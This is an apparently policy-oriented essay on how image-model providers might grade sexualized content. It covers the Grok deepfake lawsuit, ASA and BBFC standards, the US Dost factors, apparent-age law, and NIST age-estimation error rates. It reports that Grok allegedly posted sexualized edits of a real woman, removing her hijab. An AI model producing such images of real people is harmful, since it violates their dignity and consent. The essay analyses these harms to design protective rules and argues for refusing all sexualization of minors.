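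Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) describes a federal complaint of 18 November in California by the founder of the website MuslimGirl.com. Al-Khatahtbeh alleges that users prompted Grok under a photograph of her in a fur coat and hijab, and that Grok posted sexualized versions, including one without the hijab. According to the complaint, the removal of the hijab "was not incidental to the sexualization" and targeted her religious identity. The allegations are unproven, and Bot Mutiny had seen no response from the companies when it reported them.

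The first claim relies on a California statute that, according to the complaint, covers sexually explicit material created or altered digitally. A picture that changed only the hijab would probably not be sexually explicit, so the allegation about the hijab seems to depend on the bikini and lingerie pictures that came with it. The order she asks for is broader and would make the companies refuse any request to remove clothing from an identifiable real person. That wording has the considerable advantage of covering the hijab without mentioning religion, but it would also make the companies refuse a user who wanted a friend's winter coat edited out of a holiday picture.

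The rule against removing head coverings is narrower, and a model can apply it without the knowledge that the Australian definition requires, which is what a woman consistently wears in public. A single photograph doesn't show that, but it does show whether she was wearing a headscarf at the time. The rule will sometimes protect a scarf worn because of the rain, but this mistake is minor, since the user loses only one edit.

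A rule about dress won't cover everything the coalition had in mind. The Law Commission heard that people use pictures of someone drinking alcohol, or kissing a person from another community, to expose them to so-called honour-based abuse. An edit that puts a glass of wine in a woman's hand could endanger her in the same way, but it isn't sexualized, so it belongs under a rule on deceptive pictures of real people.

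### How regulators grade adult material

Advertising and film regulators have used context for much longer to decide who should see a picture and where. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces a code under which it judges offence by the context, medium, audience, product and prevailing standards. For posters, this produces a rough scale of placement. Mildly sexual images can appear anywhere, more suggestive ones must stay away from schools, conventionally by at least 100 metres, and overtly sexual ones are unsuitable for posters, though an adult magazine might carry them.

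In 2022 the ASA ruled against an Adidas sports bra campaign that showed rows of cropped photographs of women's bare breasts. It accepted that the pictures were neither sexual nor objectifying, but considered them explicit nudity that was unsuitable for the media in which they appeared. It noted that the bras were mentioned only in the text, and found that the posters would reach people of all ages. It also objected to the version on Twitter, because followers of a sportswear account would not expect nudity there.

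Two years later the ASA considered Calvin Klein posters. One showed the singer FKA twigs with a denim shirt drawn partly around her body, leaving the side of her buttocks and half of one breast visible. In January 2024 the ASA held that the poster presented her as a sexual object. In March, after public criticism, it withdrew that finding and published its reasons, but still held the image too sexual for a medium that anyone might see. It cleared two posters of the model Kendall Jenner in the same campaign, partly because people expect a certain amount of bare skin in lingerie advertising.

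The British Board of Film Classification (BBFC) has a more explicit ladder. In substance, its guidelines on sex and nudity run as follows.

| Category | Sexual activity | Nudity |
|---|---|---|
| U | Very mild, such as kissing | Occasional, with no sexual context |
| PG | Implied at most, discreet and infrequent | With no sexual context |
| 12A and 12 | Brief and discreet | Brief and discreet if the context is sexual |
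| 15 | Shown, usually without strong detail | No limit outside a sexual context |
| 18 | Strong simulated sex; real sex only where the context exceptionally justifies it | Few limits |
| R18 | Explicit sex between consenting adults, in works made mainly to arouse | Few limits |

On this scale, context separates nudity from sexual nudity at the lower steps. Near the top, it can allow an 18 rating for material that would otherwise be rated R18, which only licensed sex shops may sell. Michael Winterbottom's film *9 Songs* (2004) is the usual example. The actors have real sex on screen, but the BBFC passed the film uncut at 18 because the scenes helped portray a relationship.

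The same scene may no longer be justified once it is taken out of the film. UK law on extreme pornography, a separate offence, excludes images from works that the BBFC has classified. Ofcom tells platforms that an extract can lose that protection if someone appears to have extracted it solely or principally for sexual arousal. An image model normally produces a standalone picture, which seldom has the kind of context that justified *9 Songs*.

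The scales are most useful for pictures of invented adults. A provider could set a maximum rating for each product, such as PG for a homework app and 15 for a general image generator, and give its reviewers worked examples for each rating. The scales would do little to help the lecturer, because her edited portrait would rank near the bottom of the BBFC's scale and would be far less explicit than the FKA twigs poster.

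### What an image model can know of context

Courts hear evidence about setting, and the ASA knows where a poster was displayed, but a model has to rely on the request, any uploaded photograph and any system prompt from the operator.

| Fact about context | Who relies on it | What a model has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Where the original photograph was taken | English law, for genuine pictures | The upload, if there is one |
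| Whether the person chose to be seen that way | English and US law | Usually nothing beyond the user's word |
| What the person always wears in public | Australian law | One photograph |
| The product or purpose | ASA | The user's word, or a system prompt from, say, a swimwear shop |
| Where the picture will appear | ASA, BBFC | Usually nothing, unless the tool publishes it |

The last row has an exception. When Grok answered a post on X, the company knew the picture would appear in public, often directly beneath the victim's own photograph. A provider in that position knows as much about placement as a poster company does. It can reasonably apply a stricter grade to what its tool posts in public than to what the tool returns in a private session, although privacy does not make an edit of a real person acceptable.

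Providers also know the context of the tool. Since 29 June 2026, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make or supply a generator of purported intimate images, punishable by up to three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person, "having regard to all the circumstances", would consider the tool to be for generating such images. Those circumstances would presumably include its name, advertising and default settings, all of which the provider chose. Taking all reasonable steps to prevent non-consensual images is a defence.

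When a model edits a photograph, the original scene is the most reliable evidence of setting, because the model generated the scene in the edited image. Even so, a policy should give it little weight. A woman photographed at the beach in a wetsuit has not agreed to a picture of herself in a string bikini, even if bikinis are common there. And a swimwear company may shoot its catalog in a studio, where people don't ordinarily wear bikinis. A rule that allowed swimwear only in places where people swim would wrongly allow the bikini edit and refuse the catalog image.

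### Whose convention

Conventions also differ between countries. Topless sunbathing is familiar on some French beaches but would attract a lot of attention on many American ones. In some places, a woman with uncovered hair attracts as much attention. An English court can apply the phrase "ordinarily seen in public" because it can take the public to be the English one, but an image model with users in a hundred countries has no such default.

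Following the custom of the user's location would give people in different places different answers to the same request, and the person in the photograph may live somewhere else. Following the strictest custom anywhere would rule out swimwear catalogs and much ordinary portrait photography.

For edits of real people, the provider can largely avoid choosing whose conventions to apply. The clothes in the original photograph are some evidence of how that person was willing to appear, in her own country and by her own standards. A rule that compares the result with the original protects a woman in a hijab in Jakarta and a woman in a business suit in London, and the provider doesn't need to know either city's customs. The evidence is imperfect, since somebody may have taken the original without her knowledge.

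Invented adults have no original to compare with, so the provider has to pick a convention for them. This need not be a serious problem. Film boards in different countries routinely give the same film different ratings, and distributors accept this because a rating describes what a local audience will tolerate. The BBFC revises its guidelines every few years after consulting the public, and its 2024 revision moved some sex scenes from 12A to 15. A provider could likewise publish its scale, with a date and examples, and let operators choose a stricter level for their own market. Outsiders who disagreed with the scale could still check whether the model followed it.

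## Pose and focus: the Dost factors and their critics

A list of exposed body parts gives the same result for the adult swimmer on the starting block and the adult swimmer on the bed, although the pictures differ in pose and in what the camera centers on. American courts have argued about both features for forty years, mostly in cases about sexual images of children, because a federal statute requires them to decide whether such an image is a "lascivious exhibition". The six questions they usually use, known as the *Dost factors*, are of some use for a policy on pictures of adults, but not for deciding which pictures of minors a model may produce.

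### One undefined word

Federal law in the United States prohibits images of minors engaged in "sexually explicit conduct". The Kansas Federal Public Defender's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), which asked the Supreme Court to hear a dispute over the Dost factors, sets out the five-part definition. Four parts name acts, such as intercourse. The fifth is the "lascivious exhibition of the anus, genitals, or pubic area of any person", so an image can be illegal without showing a sexual act. Congress has never defined "lascivious". The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026), filed in a similar case, uses dictionary definitions, including "tending to arouse sexual desire".

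The original statute, from 1978, used the word "lewd" and covered only obscene material, a narrow category in American law. In 1982 the Supreme Court held in *New York v. Ferber* that a state could ban sexual images of children whether or not they were obscene, because the ban is meant to protect the child, not the audience. Two years later Congress removed the obscenity requirement and replaced "lewd" with "lascivious".

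Gordon Thompson Jr., chief judge of a federal trial court in California, had to apply the new word in *United States v. Dost* (1986). He declined to write a comprehensive definition, which he said legal scholars had struggled with for years. Instead, he proposed that whoever decides the facts, whether a judge or a jury, should consider six questions, "among any others that may be relevant":

1. Is the "focal point" of the image on the child's genitalia or pubic area?
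2. Is the setting "sexually suggestive", meaning a place or pose generally associated with sexual activity?
3. Is the child in an "unnatural pose" or "inappropriate attire", considering the child's age?
4. Is the child "fully or partially clothed, or nude"?
5. Does the image suggest "sexual coyness or a willingness to engage in sexual activity"?
6. Is the image "intended or designed to elicit a sexual response in the viewer"?

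Thompson added that an image need not meet all six, and that the decision should depend on its overall content and the child's age. He did not weight the questions or say how many must point toward lasciviousness.

The questions also overlap. Pose comes up under both setting and attire, and "willingness" is hard to judge without considering pose. A court that simply counted affirmative answers could therefore count pose three times.

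Thompson wrote the Dost factors for children only. He thought a lascivious exhibition of a child would differ from one of an adult because a young child has no experience of sexual coyness. He still included coyness as a factor, which critics soon pointed out. The limit to children matters because the TAKE IT DOWN Act, through the definition it borrows, may bring the phrase "lascivious exhibition" into cases about adults. Two of the most concrete questions a court would then face, those about pose and attire, are tied to the age of a child.

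### Spread without agreement

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld one of the convictions in 1987 but called the trial court's standard "over-generous to the defendant". There are twelve regional appeals courts, and each binds the trial courts in its own territory. Despite this criticism, by the time the First Circuit decided *United States v. Amirault* in 1999, the Third and Tenth Circuits used the list, and the Fifth Circuit had approved the same questions without citing their origin.

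The Fourth Circuit endorsed the Dost factors in 2024, bringing the total to ten of the twelve circuits by one count. That count is generous, since it includes the First Circuit, whose endorsement has always been lukewarm. The Seventh Circuit discourages trial judges from reading the factors to juries. The D.C. Circuit rejects them and requires what the Supreme Court has called "hard core" sexual conduct.

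Courts that accept the list apply it differently. The Third Circuit has held that an image must meet more than one of the factors, but the Tenth Circuit has declined to require that. Trial judges in the Eighth Circuit may use a longer version, described in *United States v. Guy Wilson* (2025), that adds two questions from a 1990 case. The jury in *United States v. Matthew McCoy* (2024) also received a longer list, and the judge told jurors, "You decide what weight, if any, to give to each of these factors."

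Appeals courts also disagree about how closely to review a finding that an image is lascivious, so the review a defendant gets has depended partly on where the trial took place. According to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Steen* (2011), the Third, Eighth and Tenth Circuits decided the question afresh, while the Ninth Circuit and the Fifth itself overturned a finding only if it was clearly wrong.

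The Department of Justice calls the remaining disagreement among the circuits "narrow", while the Kansas Federal Public Defender, representing a convicted man, calls it "widespread". Both are advocates, and they differ partly because they are counting different things. Most circuits consult the same six questions but disagree on what a jury should do with the answers. In 2024, the Supreme Court turned down at least five petitions raising similar claims.

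### Images of clothed minors

The most far-reaching decision on the phrase is the Third Circuit's *United States v. Knox* (1994), which considered whether an exhibition can be lascivious when clothing covers the body parts that the statute names. The court had already answered yes in 1992. While the case was before the Supreme Court, the government's own lawyers argued for a narrower reading, and the justices sent the case back for reconsideration.

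According to the Department of Justice's 2026 brief, President Clinton then denounced his solicitor general's reasoning, the Senate unanimously passed a non-binding resolution condemning it, and the Third Circuit reinstated the convictions. The court read "exhibition" in its ordinary sense, as a display meant to draw attention to the genitals or pubic area to excite the viewer, which is possible through clothing.

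A later case shows how the rule fares in practice. In the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Donoho* (2023), the main dispute about the word was over what the trial judge should have told the jury. A magistrate judge, who handles preliminary matters for the trial judge, had drafted an instruction in June 2020 that stated the clothing rule expressly and listed the six factors. The lawyers then argued for months:

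- The defense first asked to keep the list. It later wanted only four of the questions, without those on nudity and on the image's design, and later still a one-sentence definition from an earlier case.
- The prosecution did not object to the list at first, then opposed it. When the trial judge offered his own definition, the prosecution disliked it so much that it said it would prefer the list after all.

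The final jury instructions left out both the list and the sentence about clothing. The judge told jurors that nudity alone does not make an image lascivious, that the image must tend to arouse sexual desire, and that it must either focus on the listed parts or be "otherwise sexually suggestive". The Seventh Circuit upheld this instruction. It also quoted *Knox* approvingly on the harm done to a child in clothed images, so the omission doesn't suggest that the court doubts the rule.

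Both sides changed their minds about whether the list would help them, which is odd for a test meant to clarify the law. Judge Frank Easterbrook agreed with the outcome only because an earlier decision required it, and he called that decision's definition "hopelessly vague".

### Too narrow, too broad

The First Circuit grew less comfortable with the factors over its two main decisions. In *Amirault* it said they gave "some guidance", but were "neither comprehensive nor necessarily applicable in every situation". Seven years later, in *United States v. Frabizio* (2006), it reversed a trial judge who had treated the list as the limit of what the statute covers. It wrote that the factors had produced "myriad disputes" that led courts away from the statutory language. It preferred to give the jury the statute itself, which "needs no adornment". It compared "lascivious" to "beyond a reasonable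 doubt", which it also advises judges not to define because most attempts make matters worse.

Judge Patrick Higginbotham (2011), concurring in *United States v. Steen*, made the same complaint more sharply. He wrote that the factors "continue to pull courts away from the statutory language" and that many courts had treated them as equivalent to the statute. He agreed with the panel's opinion, which had itself applied the six factors, but objected to relying on them too heavily. He thought it mattered most whether the image showed what the statute describes, because Congress set that standard, while the factors came from "a lonely decision of a district court".

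Critics who find the list too narrow mostly object to the coyness factor. A juror who reads it may conclude that an image is lawful unless the child seems to invite sex, although Congress did not require this. *Frabizio* cites this misreading as one way the factors could narrow the statute. Prosecutors raise the problem, as do judges who put the harm to the child first.

Defendants usually argue that the Dost factors are too broad. They fear that the factor on clothing will let jurors convict for nudity alone, and that the factor on whether an image is designed to elicit a sexual response will let them convict a person for his fantasies. There is a separate dispute over how much a viewer's or photographer's purpose should count. The law professor Amy Adler, whom the First Circuit quotes, wrote in 2001 that the test had produced "a profoundly incoherent body of case law". She also warned that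 it threatens ordinary pictures of children, because people with a sexual interest in children can find almost any picture of a child arousing.

A test that lists factors without weights can easily be both too narrow and too broad. A juror who follows the instructions will acquit too often if they give coyness great weight, and convict too often if they give nudity great weight.

Courts have reached opposite conclusions using the same Dost factors. In *Amirault*, the trial judge found an image lascivious under the six factors, and three appeals judges disagreed. The trial judge's finding had helped raise the sentence to 60 months, while the guideline for possession alone suggested 27 to 33. The appeals judges conceded that others might differ with some of their "judgment calls". In *Steen*, the jury was given the factors and convicted, but the appeals court applied them and found the evidence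 insufficient. In *Frabizio*, the trial judge concluded from the factors that no reasonable jury could find the images lascivious, but three appeals judges thought one could.

Cases like these overstate the disagreement, since easy images rarely lead to appeals. But a policy on borderline images deals mostly with hard cases, so appealed cases are the relevant sample.

### The defense of the test

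Defenders of the Dost factors reply that the critics are attacking a definition the courts never adopted. Judges usually tell jurors that the six factors are a guide, that other features may matter, and that no set number of factors is required. The Second Circuit took this view in *United States v. Rivera* (2008). It accepted that the factors were imperfect but thought nobody had much improved on them. It also thought they brought discipline to the deliberations of jurors who may be too revolted to look carefully at the evidence.

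The alternatives also have problems. If jurors are given only the word "lascivious" and told to use common sense, each applies a personal definition, and the losing party cannot tell what decided the case. The D.C. Circuit's reading is clearer, but it excludes images that most other courts consider plainly covered by the statute. Judge Juan Torruella, who agreed with the result in *Frabizio* but not its reasoning, wanted to give courts more guidance than the majority did. He would have had courts consider harm to the depicted child first, and he accepted that what counts as harmful depends partly on cultural norms. His approach is closer to the purpose of the law but not much easier to apply to a picture.

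The argument is fairly convincing as a defense of jury instructions. Jurors who discuss the same six questions will probably overlook less than jurors who discuss one vague word. Some defenders think the unevenness would shrink if the Supreme Court adopted the test and settled the open disputes. The Court could settle whether one factor is enough, but it could not easily say how to weigh a suggestive setting against a neutral pose without turning the guide into the rigid formula that its defenders say it isn't.

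### What pose and focal point add for adults

A list of exposed body parts and a rule about setting both miss pictures that are sexual because of how they are framed. A rule about the picture's focal point covers these better, including the "creepshots" that the Law Commission left out of its proposed offences. A provider could refuse to crop or reframe a photograph of a clothed adult stranger so that it centers on the breasts, buttocks or groin. Someone could then check whether the model had followed the rule by comparing the original photograph with the output.

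Two of the court's questions are of little use to labelers. A labeler cannot see whether a picture is meant to arouse. Coyness is visible only in a loose sense. The First Circuit called it "a relatively vague and subjective term", since almost any expression short of open invitation might qualify. With adults, labelers may also read a woman's half-smile as flirtatious and a man's as friendly.

The other factors can become questions that a labeler answers by looking at the image. What is at the center of the frame, and is the face in it? Is the person standing, sitting or lying down? Would the activity shown explain the pose? For example, a yoga mat and a class in the picture would explain why someone is lying on the floor with one leg raised.

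Such answers can be consistent without producing a consistent grade. Suppose a user asks an image model for a portrait of an invented 55-year-old novelist. The novelist lies on a hotel bed in a buttoned linen suit, shoes off, half smiling at the camera, face centered in the frame.

| Question, adapted for adults | What the labeler records | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Focal point | The face | Not sexualized |
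| Setting | A hotel bed | Sexualized |
| Pose or attire out of place | Lying down in a suit | Unclear: seductive, or tired from a book tour |
| Clothing | Fully dressed | Not sexualized |
| Coyness or willingness | A half-smile, eyes on the lens | Sexualized, or merely friendly |
| Designed to arouse | Nothing that settles it | Unclear |

One reviewer grades the portrait suggestive, giving most weight to the bed, the pose and the look into the lens, which together are a familiar convention of seduction. Another gives most weight to the suit and the framing and grades it non-sexual. Neither has misread the picture or misapplied the test. They would probably agree on nearly every entry in the middle column, so training them to look more carefully would not settle the disagreement.

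If each question had a yes or no answer, there would be 64 possible sets of answers. The unweighted test settles the cases where the answers are all yes or all no, and leaves most of the rest to the reviewer. A court can tolerate that because it decides one case at a time and has to hear the evidence anyway. A provider can decide all 64 results in advance, most simply by asking the questions in a fixed order. For example, a picture of an adult could count as suggestive if the frame centers on the breasts, buttocks or groin, and otherwise only if the pose imitates a sexual act. Setting and expression alone would never decide the result. Every reviewer would then classify the novelist's portrait as non-sexual.

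This ordering also produces mistakes. A catalog picture of men's briefs, cropped from waist to knee, would count as sexual because it centers on the groin, though it isn't erotic. The UK's advertising regulator accepted that even Adidas's cropped photographs of bare breasts were not sexual. But an adult in lingerie sitting upright on a bed, with the face centered, would count as non-sexual, which few people would accept. The provider could add an exception for product pictures and count underwear as a factor in bedroom settings. Each repair makes the rule longer, but the mistakes are predictable, and an outsider can point to the line that caused them. With the unweighted list, a critic can say only that the reviewer should have weighed things differently.

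### No scale for minors

None of this carries over to pictures of anyone under 18. The Dost factors help courts decide whether someone who made or kept an image is guilty of a serious crime. Producing such an image carries a minimum sentence of fifteen years, according to the *Steen* opinion, and prosecutors must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. In *Amirault*, the First Circuit examined the question afresh because the First Amendment requires judges to keep categories of unprotected speech narrow. These are good reasons for courts to be careful before they convict, but they have no bearing on a model's decision to refuse a request, because a refusal carries no criminal penalty.

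An image can therefore sexualize a child and still fall short of what a court would call lascivious. A provider that used the legal test as its limit would be offering to produce sexualized pictures of children up to the legal line, and experienced judges disagree about where that line is. The First Circuit also left open in *Frabizio* whether jurors may consider how an image came to be made, and someone grading a generated picture may have no such history.

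A scale from non-sexual through suggestive to explicit makes sense for adults because a provider may reasonably allow some suggestive content. For minors, a policy should allow none, and it should refuse every request to sexualize a child, clothed or not, real or invented. It should not ask a model or a reviewer to estimate how many of the six Dost factors the result would meet, because needing to apply them to a picture of a child is already a reason to refuse it.

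Adler's criticism suggests another drawback of grading. She objects that the test makes jurors look at pictures of children through the eyes of an abuser, which is disturbing to ask even of twelve people in a single trial. A provider that graded such pictures would ask it of its reviewers every working day. Ordinary pictures of children, such as a class photograph or a birthday party, don't need this scrutiny, and the refusal need not extend to them.

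## Apparent age: deciding when a person looks under 18

A policy that grades pictures of adults and prohibits sexualizing minors needs a way to determine who is an adult. "Age" can mean three things. *Actual age* is counted from a person's date of birth. *Apparent age* is how old the person in the picture looks. *Stated age* is the age someone claims, as when a user types "she is 25" under an upload. The three often differ, and an invented person has no actual age.

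The main laws on sexual images of children do not treat stated age as decisive, because anyone can type any age. They use either actual or apparent age, often depending on whether the image is a real photograph.

### Actual age in American law

The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter*, which is section 2256 of Title 18, defines a minor as any person under eighteen. Its definition of child pornography, the statute's name for CSAM, covers images of sexually explicit conduct in three situations:

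- Someone used a real minor to produce the image.
- The image is digital or computer-generated and is, or is "indistinguishable from", an image of a minor. An ordinary viewer would have to conclude that it shows an actual minor, and drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings don't count.
- Someone created or altered the image so that an "identifiable minor" appears to engage in the conduct.

An identifiable minor is someone recognizable as an actual person, for example by their face. Prosecutors don't have to prove who the person is. The term covers anyone who was under 18 when the image was made or altered, and anyone "whose image as a minor was used" to make it. A woman who is now 40 is therefore protected if somebody alters her school photograph.

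Congress had tried a broader test in 1996, when it extended the definition to any picture that "is, or appears to be," of a minor in such conduct. This wording covered computer-made images and films with adult actors who looked young. The Free Speech Coalition, a trade association for the adult film industry, went to court because its members, who did not employ minors, feared prosecution over actors who could pass for minors.

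In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held the 1996 wording unconstitutional. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion started from the reasoning in *Ferber* that a ban is meant to protect the child shown, but the 1996 wording also banned pictures made without harming any child. *Ferber* had mentioned that a film that needed such a scene could lawfully use an adult who looked younger.

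The government had argued that abusers might use such images to seduce children, that the images might encourage abuse, and that prosecutors could no longer prove a child was real once computers could imitate one. The majority replied that the state may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech. The argument about proof is much stronger than it was in 2002, because image generators can now imitate real children. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result, had said that a narrower law might be constitutional if that happened.

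Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have let Congress ban computer-made images that are virtually indistinguishable from real ones, but she agreed with the majority that it could not ban pictures of adults who look young. In 2003 Congress replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable", which is close to her position. It also gave most defendants a defense if everyone shown was an adult when the picture was made, or if no actual minor was used. The second defense is unavailable when the picture shows an identifiable minor.

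American law treats a genuine photograph of a 22-year-old who looks younger as a photograph of an adult. But *Ashcroft* limits only what Congress may punish, so a private company can still refuse such pictures. Kennedy's main reason for the ruling is also weak when a stranger alters a photograph, because the person shown is real and never agreed to act in anything.

### The impression a picture conveys

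In England and Wales, the *Protection of Children Act 1978* covers indecent photographs of children, meaning anyone under 18, and also *pseudo-photographs*, which are images that appear to be photographs, whether made by computer or otherwise. Under section 7(8), courts must treat a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if it conveys the impression that the person shown is a child. The same applies if that is the predominant impression, even though some of the physical characteristics are an adult's.

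Most realistic output from an image model is a pseudo-photograph, and so is a realistic edit. Proof that the person shown is an adult therefore doesn't help if the picture gives the impression of a child. A separate offence of possessing certain obscene drawings and other non-photographic images of children uses nearly the same test, so the American exemption for cartoons has no equivalent there.

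For a real photograph, English law uses the person's actual age, and not knowing that age gives the photographer little defence. In *Regina v Hashim Hussain*, a 2022 case, the defence argued that there was no evidence that the defendant knew or suspected that two of the people concerned were under 18. The trial judge rejected the argument. The offence under the 1978 Act is to take an indecent photograph of a child, and its wording does not include knowledge of the child's age.

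The impression test also decides which English law applies to a sexual edit. A purported intimate image must appear to show an adult, and making one is an offence only without consent. If the edit gives the impression of showing a child, the 1978 Act applies and consent is irrelevant.

The European Union's *Directive 2011/93/EU* (2011) sets minimum rules that member states must write into their criminal law. Article 2(c) covers material showing a child, realistic images of a child, and material showing "any person appearing to be a child" in sexually explicit conduct. On its own, the last phrase would cover the adult actors whom *Ashcroft* protected. But Article 5(7) lets each member state decide whether to punish cases where the person was actually 18 or older at the time, so the same photograph can be lawful in one EU country and criminal in another. The 2024 proposal for a new directive,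 reproduced by the Dutch legislation-tracking site Parlementaire Monitor, keeps the words "appearing to be a child" but renames the material "child sexual abuse material".

| Law | Genuine photograph | Made or altered image |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Actual age | Apparent age if the image is realistic; actual age if it shows an identifiable person |
| England and Wales | Actual age | The impression conveyed, whatever the actual age |
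| European Union | Actual age; apparent age too, unless the member state exempts adults who look young | Apparent age |

A provider that operates in all three places needs to consider both proof of age and apparent age. English law may disregard proof that a person is an adult, and in all three places a genuine photograph of a 17-year-old who looks 25 is a photograph of a minor.

### Adult models who looked younger

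Advertising regulation has a much lower threshold for a breach than these criminal laws. Rule 4.8 of the code written by the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) and enforced by the ASA prohibits advertisements from sexualizing anyone who is under 18 or appears to be. An advertisement can breach the rule without containing nudity or a sexual act. The only exception is for advertisements whose main function is to protect under-18s or promote their welfare, such as a safe-sex campaign, provided that any sexual portrayal isn't excessive.

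ASA's *New rules prohibiting the sexualisation of under-18s in advertising* explains why the rule, in force since 2 January 2018, covers anyone who looks under 18. Sexual portrayals may lead some adults to see under-18s in general as sexual beings, and may pressure some under-18s to see themselves that way. Both harms depend on how old the model looks to viewers, so they can occur even when the model is an adult.

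The ASA had already reasoned like this in cases about adults, although its threshold was then 16. In 2015 it banned a Miu Miu advertisement in *Vogue* even though the actress in it was in her early twenties. It thought that her youthful appearance, together with the make-up and clothes, made her look under 16, and that the advertisement presented her in a sexualized way. That year it also banned pictures on American Apparel's website for the same reason, although the company said its model was an adult.

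The Miu Miu reasoning is useful to a policy writer because it bases apparent age on the whole picture, including styling as well as the face. An edit can change styling, so a provider that checked only the uploaded photograph could miss that its own model had made the person look under 18. The provider therefore has to check the edited image too.

The rule also applies to drawn characters. Mondaq's *ASA says game over to sexualised anime ads targeting UK viewers* describes a ruling on three YouTube advertisements from June 2025 that used drawn characters to promote a gaming platform. The characters had no real age, so the ASA could consider only how old they seemed.

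Lowering the threshold to "seems under 18" can make decisions inconsistent. Most people can tell a ten-year-old from an adult at a glance, but 17-year-olds and 19-year-olds look much alike, so two reviewers may easily disagree about a particular face. This gives providers a reason to want a numerical standard instead.

### How well software estimates age

The best public evidence comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests facial analysis software. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) ran age estimators on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and police mugshots. NIST accepts new entries to the evaluation, and the August 2025 edition covered 33 algorithms.

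NIST's basic measure is the *mean absolute error*, the average difference between estimated and actual age, whether the estimate is too high or too low. For people aged 18 to 24 photographed in immigration offices, it ranged from 2.2 years for the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) cites 3.08 years from NIST's record. Error grows with age. On visa photographs, the most accurate algorithm was off by about four months for babies under one and by 3.5 years for 30-year-olds.

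To measure how often a minor passes for an adult, which an average error doesn't show, NIST sets a cut-off above the legal age and counts the younger people whose estimates reach it. With a cut-off of 25, the three best algorithms passed between 1.9% and 2.4% of 17-year-olds, and the worst passed 52%. Even the lowest rate for 20-year-olds was about 10%.

NIST has since updated the figures. In the 15 May 2026 edition, the lowest false positive rate with this cut-off is 1.7%, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. The article also reports that error fell for East African men and women in one leading developer's new algorithm. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) reports that the rankings change with the ages that matter most, demographics,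 image resolution and the cut-off.

In the 2025 edition, 30 of the 33 algorithms wrongly passed girls aged 14 to 17 more often than boys the same age. One of the more accurate products, from the company Yoti, passed 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys.

NIST has no figures for skin tone, and Hanaoka and colleagues explain why. The usual scale, the Fitzpatrick skin type, is a dermatological measure of how easily skin burns in the sun, and it measures pigmentation poorly. Software also can't reliably determine skin type from a photograph, because lighting and camera settings alter the color. Skin tone is also only one of many features, including the shape of the jaw or the brow, that an algorithm may have learned to use.

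NIST uses region of birth as a rough substitute for ethnicity, and error rates differ widely between regions. With the cut-off at 25, one algorithm from Innovatrics passed 4.8% of 17-year-olds on average, but 22% of 17-year-old girls born in West Africa and 0.4% of 17-year-old boys born in East Asia. A provider that looked only at the average would miss these differences in protection. It is better to choose the algorithm and the cut-off by the results for the worst-served group than to set separate cut-offs for different groups, which would require guessing people's ethnicity from their faces.

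NIST's photographs are also more uniform than a typical upload. Visa and immigration pictures show one face, from the front, under controlled light. Most algorithms did worse on webcam pictures taken at the border, and the tests did not measure the effect of disguises or cosmetics.

### Where to put the cut-off

As a simplified illustration, if an age estimator is right on average and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years, the share of estimates at or above a cut-off *T* for a person of actual age *a* is 1 − Φ((*T* − *a*) / 3). Here Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With a cut-off of 18, 37% of estimates for a 17-year-old would be 18 or higher.

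| Actual age | Passes as adult, cut-off 18 | Passes as adult, cut-off 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 37% | 0.4% |
| 18 | 50% | 1% |
| 20 | 75% | 5% |
| 22 | 91% | 16% |
| 25 | 99% | 50% |
| 30 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

A cut-off at the legal age of 18 lets through more than a third of 17-year-olds. Raising it to 25 removes almost all of these mistakes but blocks 84% of 22-year-olds and half of 25-year-olds. The lecturer, who is 35, would pass under either cut-off, but that would settle only her age, not the question of consent.

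The example is optimistic. A standard deviation of three years corresponds to a mean absolute error of about 2.4 years, which is near the best NIST results for young adults. But the algorithm with an average error of 2.2 years still passed 2.4% of 17-year-olds at a threshold of 25, six times the share in the table. Extreme errors are more common than a bell curve predicts, and errors are not centered on the right age for every person. Hanaoka and colleagues tested the estimators on nearly 2,000 daily self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took over more than twenty years. The algorithms systematically overestimated his age, often by about five years. Averaging the estimates from several photographs doesn't correct this kind of error.

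Whether raising the cut-off from 18 to 25 is worthwhile depends partly on how often requests show minors and how often they show young adults. Based on the table, the higher cut-off stops about 37 more of every hundred requests that show 17-year-olds, but wrongly refuses 75 more of every hundred that show 22-year-olds. If a service receives equal numbers of both, it wrongly refuses about two more requests for each additional sexual image of a minor it prevents. If requests showing 22-year-olds are a hundred times as common, it wrongly refuses about 205.

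For a sexual edit, wrongly refusing some adults seems acceptable. A wrongful refusal denies someone a picture, while a wrongful pass may produce an illegal sexual image of a real teenager, which other people can copy and nobody can reliably withdraw. This reasoning doesn't apply to an edit that brightens the sky, so the age check should apply only when the result would be sexualized. A 22-year-old who looks younger can then still get a new background for her graduation portrait.

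Shops have used a similar margin for years. Under the policy known as Challenge 25, cashiers ask for identification from any customer who looks under 25, so a 22-year-old buying wine has to show a driving licence or other proof of age. With a cut-off of 25 and equal numbers of people at every age from 18 to 71, the leading algorithms NIST tested would send roughly one adult in eight to a further check. An image model often can't offer a further check, because the user may not be the person in the photograph. Its refusal is then final, which is a heavier burden than having to show identification.

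### Adults who look young

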